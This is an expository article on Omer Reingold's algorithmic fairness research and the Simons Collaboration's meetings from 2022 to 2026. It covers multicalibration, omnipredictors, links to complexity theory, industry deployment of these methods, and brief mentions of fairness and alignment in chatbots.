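Lipton made a similar comparison with speed. Since a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, theorists have been able to measure any algorithm's running time by counting its steps, whatever the algorithm is for. Lipton could not imagine such a universal definition of fairness, because judging fairness requires knowing what the algorithm decides and about whom. He did find a narrow case in which cryptography can guarantee fairness, where a department wants to choose at random between two eligible applicants and convince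 outsiders that the choice was random.

1. The department sends each of several outside players a sealed bit, 0 or 1, which the player cannot yet read and the department can no longer change.
2. Each player tosses a coin and sends back 0 or 1.
3. The department opens the seals and adds up all the bits and all the coins. If the total is even it takes the first applicant, and if odd the second.

The choice is random if at least one player tosses a fair coin and the others answer without seeing it. The protocol works because everyone has already agreed that a lottery is the right procedure and that the two applicants are the right pool. In a comment on Lipton's post, a reader named Peter Gerdes objected that this leaves out the hard part, "deciding what property is desired". He thought people's feelings about unfairness are incoherent. It seems unfair to punish someone more because of race,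 and also unfair to give anyone a longer sentence than the best estimate of their risk supports. These feelings conflict when race and recorded risk are correlated.

The comparison with cryptography works best for prediction and much less well for deciding who should get a loan. Someone can prove that a cipher is weak by decrypting a message, but nobody can refute a definition of fairness that way, since people who agree on all the facts about COMPAS still disagree about whether it was fair. In outcome indistinguishability, the distinguisher takes the eavesdropper's place, and people with different values can still agree that they want a predictor that passes its test.

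Roth was uneasy about the word "fairness." He told Communications of the ACM that it refers broadly to how outcomes are distributed in the real world, while the measures concern narrow disparities inside an algorithm. As the field matures, he expected researchers to talk less about fairness and more about particular disparities and how to remove them. His view fits Reingold's point about the word "secret." Using narrower terms would also make the research less attractive to banks, which can advertise a fair algorithm more easily than one with a small calibration error on a list of subgroups.

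### What the definitions leave out

Other critics doubted that the problem was the lack of a right definition. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argued that an algorithm can satisfy a mathematical standard of fairness and still make oppression worse. He blamed "formal" fairness, which examines a single decision procedure in isolation, and proposed a "substantive" kind that also considers the social conditions around the decision. In the bail example, that means asking why re-arrest rates differ between groups and whether a high score should lead to jail at all. If it led to help with housing or treatment instead, the theorem about calibration and error rates would still be true, but the court's choice between them would matter much less. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024) adds that although cases of racial bias mainly motivated the research, it remains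 mostly disconnected from scholarship on racism.

In 2019, before the collaboration existed, Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged the criticism that much technical work treats an unjust status quo as fixed. They replied in *Roles for computing in social change* that computing can still be useful to people who want fundamental change. It can measure a social problem and force an institution to state its exact goals. It can also show the limits of technical remedies, as the impossibility theorem did, and draw new attention to an old injustice, as happened when readers of ProPublica's article about software began to discuss bail.

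This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't cover what happens when an agency adopts a definition and stops asking questions. The collaboration has admitted this danger on the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting 2022* page, which lists Reingold as organizer and warns that "partial models and solutions carry the risk of legitimizing discrimination". Reingold had spoken of a "huge hunger" for algorithmic fairness in industry. Some of that demand may be for a certificate to show critics, and the quick move into practice that he found exciting and scary leaves less time to find out what a certificate doesn't cover.

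Predictors often rely on proxies, facts that correlate with the outcome without causing it. At the 2022 meeting, Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher by training who works at Cornell Tech, asked when it is legitimate to use proxies and who decides.

Multicalibration does not solve the problem she raised, and it can make it more acute. Suppose that borrowers in one postcode repay with probability 0.8 and those in another with probability 0.6. To avoid judging people by their address, a bank with equal numbers of borrowers from each gives everyone a score of 0.7. If C contains the two postcodes, the flat score fails for any α below 0.1. To pass, the bank's scores must differ on average between the postcodes, whatever the reason for the difference in repayment. The bank could remove postcodes from C, but then nothing would stop a predictor from stereotyping a whole neighbourhood. The definition does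 not specify who should choose the attributes.

Reingold has conceded several of these limits in public. In Stanford Engineering's podcast *How to design algorithms with fairness in mind*, he discussed how flawed historical data can lead to unfair decisions. In a 2024 interview with IRIF, a computer science institute in Paris, published as *Interview with Omer Reingold, professor of computer science, for a Distinguished Talk*, he said that adding a smaller set of unbiased data can sometimes correct a biased set, but that in some cases no method can. He said researchers should identify those cases so that somebody has a reason to collect new data. He also wanted people to review what algorithms recommend and to moderate their reliance on them.

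The interviewer also asked about a student who might have become great but whose records gave no sign of it. Reingold suggested using predictions to decide who needs support as well as whom to admit. He noted that refusing loans to a community can discourage its members from ever applying again, while lending to people who cannot repay damages their credit records. This comes close to Green's demand that researchers look beyond the single decision. But Reingold was describing problems the field still had to solve, and the definitions he had helped create measure none of these effects.

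### The first annual meetings

The collaboration used its 2022 and 2023 meetings partly to hear from people who would ask such questions. Philosophers, economists, sociologists and medical researchers joined the theorists in New York in February 2022. Irene Lo of Stanford described work with the San Francisco school district, where letting families choose schools across the city had not reduced segregation. She and her colleagues designed a new assignment policy with the district. Using models of family choice, they predicted that the policy would cut the share of racial minorities in high-poverty schools from 29% to 11%, and in 2020 the district approved it for use from the 2024–25 school year. Her work also raised a problem for theory, since a system that respects every family's preferences may still serve some families badly if they know less about the schools than others do.

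Avrim Blum of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago challenged the usual assumption that fairness reduces accuracy by showing that a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate when its training data are biased. He also discussed employers or colleges that screen candidates in several rounds. To get the best results under a fairness requirement, each round must consider all of a candidate's earlier test scores, not just the fact that the candidate passed. This is a small step toward solving a problem Reingold had named in 2021, that components that are each fair can discriminate when combined.

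Lawyers, health care specialists and many people from industry came to the second meeting, in February 2023. The Simons Foundation described "different and at times opposing perspectives" on its page *2023 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*. Pierson presented cases of discrimination in policing, women's health and cancer risk prediction, which the theorists took as challenges to formalize. Ligett presented work with the legal scholars Ayelet Tapiero-Gordon and Alex Wood. The three argued that controlling data and protecting privacy cannot prevent all the harms that data-driven companies cause, including discrimination and the loss of personal autonomy.

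Two talks covered topics other than prediction. Bailey Flanigan of Carnegie Mellon University considered votes in which some people have much more at stake than others. If 51 voters each gain 1 from plan A, and 49 voters each gain 100 from plan B, a majority vote picks A and produces a total benefit of 51 instead of 4,900. Replacing the 100 with larger numbers increases the loss without limit. Flanigan showed that every deterministic voting rule that ignores the stakes has this defect, and that the loss is much smaller if voters also give weight to other people's interests.

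Moritz Hardt, a co-author of *Fairness Through Awareness*, studied what workers on a digital platform could achieve by coordinating changes to their own data. He and his colleagues trained a language model more than two thousand times on tens of thousands of résumés from a freelancing site. They found that a very small fraction of users could exert significant control over what the algorithm learned. Most research on fairness relies on the company to adopt a definition, but workers can use this approach without waiting for the company to act.

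Salil Vadhan, Reingold's old collaborator on the zig-zag product, spoke about how differential privacy got from theory into practice. Theorists developed it in a series of papers between 2003 and 2006. The US Census Bureau, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta have since used it on a large scale, and start-ups sell it. Vadhan asked which features of the definition and its circumstances had made this possible, and what people working on fairness could learn from them. One difference, plain from Ligett's contrast, is that an agency that wants differential privacy has a single core definition and mainly has to decide how much privacy to provide, while one that wants fairness must first choose among more than twenty definitions, some of which exclude one another.

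The collaboration's next meeting, an April 2023 workshop called "Multi-Group Fairness and the Validity of Statistical Judgment", was more technical. It was held at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, a centre for theoretical computer science, and covered how multicalibration and related ideas could be useful in statistics and data science generally, including for problems where nobody had raised a question of fairness.

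## New results and the turn to generative AI (2022 to 2026)

Reingold opened the collaboration's third annual meeting, in February 2024, with a survey talk called "ToC for Fairness" (ToC stands for theory of computing). According to the Simons Foundation's *2024 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* (2024), he credited multicalibration with "paradigm shifts" in loss minimization, the standard way to train a predictor, and in propensity scoring, a statistical method for correcting unrepresentative data. He had already called such results "unexpected consequences" of multicalibration in the abstract of an earlier talk, the University of Chicago's *Algorithmic Fairness, Loss Minimization and Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022).

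Both results, and several in complexity theory, follow from one property of a multicalibrated predictor. Among people with the same score, knowing that someone belongs to a large subgroup in C barely helps predict their outcome.

### One prediction for many decisions

Suppose a missed illness costs a hospital 10, and a test that always detects it costs 1. Leaving a patient with a risk of 0.2 untested costs 2 on average, so the test is worth doing. If the test cost 3, it would not be. The test is worth doing above a risk of 0.1 at the lower price and above 0.3 at the higher one. A yes-or-no rule trained for the lower price treats patients with risks of 0.2 and 0.9 alike, so the hospital would have to train a new rule if the price changed. A good enough risk score would work at both prices.

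Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Tauman Kalai, Reingold, Vatsal Sharan and Udi Wieder made this idea precise in 2022 with the omnipredictor, a single predictor that can be used afterwards to do well on any loss function in a large class. Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y, and let k_ℓ(v) be the action with the smallest expected loss when the outcome has probability v. Then p is an omnipredictor if

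average of ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x))) ≤ average of ℓ(y, c(x)) + ε

for every loss ℓ in the class and every decision rule c in C. The hospital trains p once and works out k_ℓ when it knows its costs.

The five researchers proved that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for every convex and Lipschitz loss, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, recount. Convex means that, for a given outcome, an average action never costs more than the average cost of the separate actions. Lipschitz means that a small change in the action changes the cost only a little. The argument takes all the people with score v and any rule c in C:

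1. By multicalibration, c's actions hardly correlate with the outcomes in this group. Its average action is therefore nearly the same for those who have the outcome and those who don't.
2. By convexity, giving everyone in the group that average action costs no more than c does, apart from a small error.
3. About a fraction v of the group has the outcome, so k_ℓ(v) is at least as good as any other single action, including the average one.

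Calibration alone would not be enough. Suppose half of the patients with a score of 0.2 smoke and have a true risk of 0.35, while the rest have a risk of 0.05. Giving all of them the cheap test costs 1 per patient, but testing only the smokers costs 0.75 on average, including 0.25 for illnesses missed among the others. With the expensive test, testing nobody costs 2 per patient, while testing only the smokers costs 1.75. If C contains the smokers, a multicalibrated predictor has to separate the two halves, which improves the decisions about both tests.

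Reingold told IRIF that the same approach can be used to decide whether to carry an umbrella and whether to launch a space shuttle. The guarantee is relative to the rules in C, so an omnipredictor may still be poor if all of those rules are poor. Someone also has to decide that a missed illness counts as a loss of 10.

### Populations nobody has studied

Propensity scoring adjusts for differences between a study's participants and the population of interest. Suppose a study has 80 young participants, 10% of whom have a disease, and 20 old participants, 40% of whom have it. The average in the study is 16%. To estimate the rate in a town that is half young and half old, a statistician would count each young participant 0.625 times and each old one 2.5 times, which gives 25%. A town with a different age mix would need new weights.

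In "Universal adaptability", published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022, Reingold and his co-authors instead trained one multicalibrated predictor on the study and averaged its scores over whichever population they were asked about. In the example, scores of 0.1 and 0.4 give 25% for the first town and the right answer for any other mixture. The general reason is the identity

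average of (y − p(x)) in the target = average of w(x)(y − p(x)) in the study

where w(x) is the weight that propensity scoring would use. Multicalibration keeps the right-hand side small whenever C contains the weighting, even if nobody knew at the time of training which weighting would matter.

The abstract on Stanford University's *Omer Reingold* page describes the method as "competitive" with propensity scoring in theory and in experiments, a claim more about convenience than greater accuracy. Like propensity scoring, the method assumes that people with the same recorded features have the same outcome rates in the study and the target. It can also be less accurate for groups that are rare in the study. If a group makes up 1% of the study and all of the target, its weight is 100, and an error of 0.001 in the study can become 0.1 in the target.

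### Back to pseudorandomness

The complexity results brought Reingold's fairness research back to a theorem he had worked on in 2008. A dense model theorem concerns a set S that makes up a substantial part of a pseudorandom set, which may itself be a tiny part of the whole domain. It states that some set M, which makes up a substantial part of the domain, is indistinguishable from S to a chosen class of tests. Mathematicians can then apply what they know about large sets to S. Ben Green and Terence Tao used such a theorem to prove that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of any length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Reingold, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Vadhan gave a more general version in terms of computation.

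In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) removed the assumption that S is part of anything pseudorandom. They took any two disjoint sets, S and V, and treated membership in S as the outcome to predict. A multicalibrated predictor divides the elements into pieces by score. Within each piece that is large enough and contains enough of both sets, no test in the class can tell members of S from members of V. With the old assumption restored, combining the pieces recovers the original theorem.

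They strengthened Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma in the same way. Under the original lemma, if every simple program gets a function wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, then simple programs do hardly better than guessing on some set containing about a fraction 2δ of the inputs. The new version gives such a set inside each large piece, for any function, and the set's size depends on how evenly the function's values are split in that piece.

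In their 2008 paper, nine years before multicalibration was defined, Reingold and his co-authors proved a version of the hardcore lemma that divides the inputs into pieces. Casacuberta and colleagues later observed that the proof constructs a multicalibrated partition. However, the complexity of that partition grows exponentially in 1/ε. Later algorithms merge pieces as well as splitting them, which keeps the complexity to a fixed power of 1/ε.

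In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) also used a result about leaked cryptographic secrets to show that a predictor cannot, in general, be simpler than the subgroups it protects. A bank that wants to protect more complex subgroups may therefore need a more complex model, whereas cryptographers can build small pseudorandom generators that fool much larger tests.

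### A cheaper condition

Full multicalibration takes a lot of data and computation, and Reingold has since studied how much multicalibration these applications need. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026), which he co-wrote, starts with multiaccuracy, the weaker requirement that the average score in each subgroup be right. A hypothetical bank with 80 borrowers in two districts shows how little multiaccuracy can guarantee.

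| District | Borrowers | Score | Number who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| North | 20 | 0.5 | 20 |
| South | 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| South | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The average score is 0.75 in the north, where 30 of 40 borrowers repay, and 0.25 in the south, where 10 of 40 do. The predictor is therefore multiaccurate on the districts. Yet at every score exactly half of the borrowers repay, so the scores don't help a bank choose among them. A bank that ignored the scores and lent to everyone in the north and nobody in the south would make the right decision on 60 of the 80.

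Casacuberta and colleagues proved that a failure like this is possible for any class C that some pseudorandom function can fool. Multiaccuracy helps only when C contains a more accurate rule. If the best rule in C is correct for 90% of people, lending to those with scores above 0.5 is correct for at least 80%. If the best rule is correct for 75%, the guarantee falls to 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

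The problem goes away if the predictor must also be calibrated over the whole population. In the example, calibration changes every score to 0.5, which is wrong on average in both districts. Correcting these errors gives scores of 0.75 in the north and 0.25 in the south, and the bank then does as well as the best rule. The paper proves that a predictor with both properties, a combination called calibrated multiaccuracy, always does at least as well as every rule in C.

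The combination is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy alone, and standard software can achieve it. For the hardcore lemma, it reduces the complexity bound from the order of 1/(ε¹²δ⁶) to 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the bound drops from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴, ignoring constants. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (November 2026) studies how much data the condition requires.

The condition that is easier to achieve, though, provides a weaker fairness guarantee. A predictor can be calibrated overall and right on average in each of two districts, even though the actual rate among people who score 0.8 is 0.9 in one district and 0.7 in the other. Only full multicalibration rules this out for every large subgroup in C.

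### Tests and deployment

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether practitioners need these algorithms at all. They ran them more than 45,000 times on nine data sets, five of them tables of records and the others text or images. For each data set they chose between 10 and 20 overlapping subgroups, such as Black women or married people over 60, and measured the calibration error in the worst-off subgroup. They compared the original multicalibration algorithm with plain loss minimization and with isotonic regression, an older method that adjusts scores over the whole population. Some of their results for worst-group error were:

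| Data and model | Loss minimization only | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits, small neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Medical visits, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Multicalibration gave simple neural networks almost no benefit on tabular data, and on the medical data it reduced the network's accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. It did help models with badly calibrated scores, such as naive Bayes, and it reduced the error in five of six experiments on text and images. The algorithm needed careful tuning and data held back from training, while isotonic regression often did nearly as well with little computation and no tuning. These results suggest that a bank with a short list of groups to protect can often do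 without the algorithm. They are weaker evidence about how well it serves its original purpose of protecting a vast number of subgroups that nobody had listed.

There is a theoretical reason why ordinary training might be enough. Błasiok and colleagues considered the neural network with n nodes that has the smallest possible squared loss, and subgroups that a network with k nodes can identify. If the larger network is miscalibrated on such a subgroup, attaching the smaller network can correct it, as in the search-and-correct loop of 2017. This adds only about k nodes and lowers the loss noticeably. So miscalibration is possible only at sizes where adding about k nodes would noticeably lower the loss, and there can't be many of those, because the loss starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 0. For k = 100 and an error of about 0.1, miscalibration is possible at no more than 10,200 sizes.

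The theorem assumes that training finds the best network of its size, which no practical method guarantees. The paper warns against reading the theorem as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks".

Meta has since used multicalibration on a large scale. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) wrote in *MCGrad* that industry had rarely used it because existing methods were slow, could make predictions worse and required engineers to list the groups. MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains a series of small decision trees to correct a model's scores, with the current score as an extra feature. A tree can then pick out people in a certain group with scores in a certain range, which is what the original loop searched for. The algorithm repeats this in rounds until predictions on held-out data stop improving.

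On 11 public data sets, MCGrad reduced the error of the worst subgroup, out of a very large collection, by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for the 2017 algorithm. The reduction was only 2.8% on the medical data where Hansen and colleagues had found little to correct, but 93% on employment data covering 3.2 million people. With more data, an algorithm can detect and correct errors in smaller subgroups, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

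At Meta, MCGrad beat the existing adjustment on 24 of 27 models in live tests, and the company adopted it for those 24. On another platform, MCGrad improved the standard measure of loss for 88.7% of 120 models, though the median improvement was just 1.4%. Median calibration error fell by 54%. In a later round with 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues traced most of the bad cases they checked to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data.

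These production figures are strong evidence that multicalibration improves predictions at scale, but because they are all averages over everyone a model scores, they do not show whether any disadvantaged group benefited. Post-processing also remains an open research problem. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), part of the difficulty is that the usual algorithms repeatedly round scores to a fixed set of values.

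### From predictors to chatbots

In his 2024 interview with IRIF, Reingold named several next steps for the field. The first was treatment effects, since a doctor needs to know whether a drug would prevent a heart attack as well as how likely one is. He also mentioned large language models, incentives for companies to act fairly, decisions that many institutions make at the same time, and long-term consequences. The collaboration had begun work on some of these. In February he had discussed its research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers screen applicants with the same software and so may all reject the same person.

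Language models dominated the next meeting, in February 2025. Kalai, one of the inventors of omnipredictors, now worked at OpenAI and spoke about "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the person using a chatbot. Most earlier research concerned institutions that judge people, such as an employer sorting résumés. A chatbot may help someone write a résumé, and its answer is open-ended text, so definitions based on error rates do not necessarily apply. Multicalibration is also hard to apply, since it needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't.

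Kalai and his colleagues looked for cases in which ChatGPT adapted its answers to the user in unwelcome ways. According to the Simons Foundation's page *2025 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* (2025), reinforcement learning after the main training significantly reduced these biases. This was a company's evaluation of its own product. Deciding what counts as unwelcome is also a social choice of the kind Reingold wrote about in 2012.

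Boaz Barak, a theorist at Harvard and OpenAI, discussed alignment, the problem of making AI models reliably follow human intentions. In his method, deliberative alignment, developers teach a model the text of its safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers. Models trained this way are harder to trick and refuse fewer harmless requests. Whoever writes the rules still decides what they say. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann addressed that problem at the same meeting, arguing that a few companies set the agenda for AI without democratic authority while the public bears the risks.

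The fifth meeting, in February 2026, was closer to the list Reingold had given IRIF. Blum presented a model of "pessimism traps", in which members of a community see others avoid an ambitious choice, conclude that it would fail for them too, and avoid it themselves. He showed that an algorithm can sometimes break the cycle even without knowing which choices are best for which community. The work addresses Reingold's worry that refusing loans to a community discourages later applicants.

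Natalie Collina of the University of Pennsylvania dealt with incentives, using the example of a doctor who consults AI models from several drug companies, none of which shares the doctor's aims. If some weighted average of the companies' aims matches the doctor's, competition among the companies can give the doctor results as good as a perfectly aligned model would.

Dwork's talk that year showed that older ideas can apply to language models. She and her colleagues built an AI interviewer to assess job-seekers' skills, because equally qualified people may boast or be modest when they describe themselves. They required the covariance between a person's manner of speaking and the assessment's error to be small. This requirement has the same form as multiaccuracy, with manner of speaking in place of a subgroup. The approach works because skill, unlike the quality of a chatbot's answer, gives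 the designers something definite to measure errors against.

Charlotte Peale, a doctoral student at Stanford, presented another link to multicalibration. A model is not well multicalibrated if and only if a separately trained program can predict where the model will make errors better than the model itself can. Other talks on the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* (2026) programme covered medical models, legal evidence about AI and food benefits. In an experiment by Allison Koenecke of Cornell Tech, social workers judged eligibility for those benefits more accurately with suggestions from a language model, but their gains levelled off as the suggestions improved, probably because the workers distrusted them. No talk in 2025 or 2026 focused mainly on treatment effects, the first item on Reingold's list.

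The sixth meeting is scheduled for 4 and 5 February 2027. The Simons Foundation's *2027 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* page lists speakers including Kleinberg, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Simon Marshall of Google DeepMind. Their topics are still to be announced. The page gives no end date for the grant, but the seven-year maximum would run out around the start of 2028, so this would be the last February meeting within the grant period.
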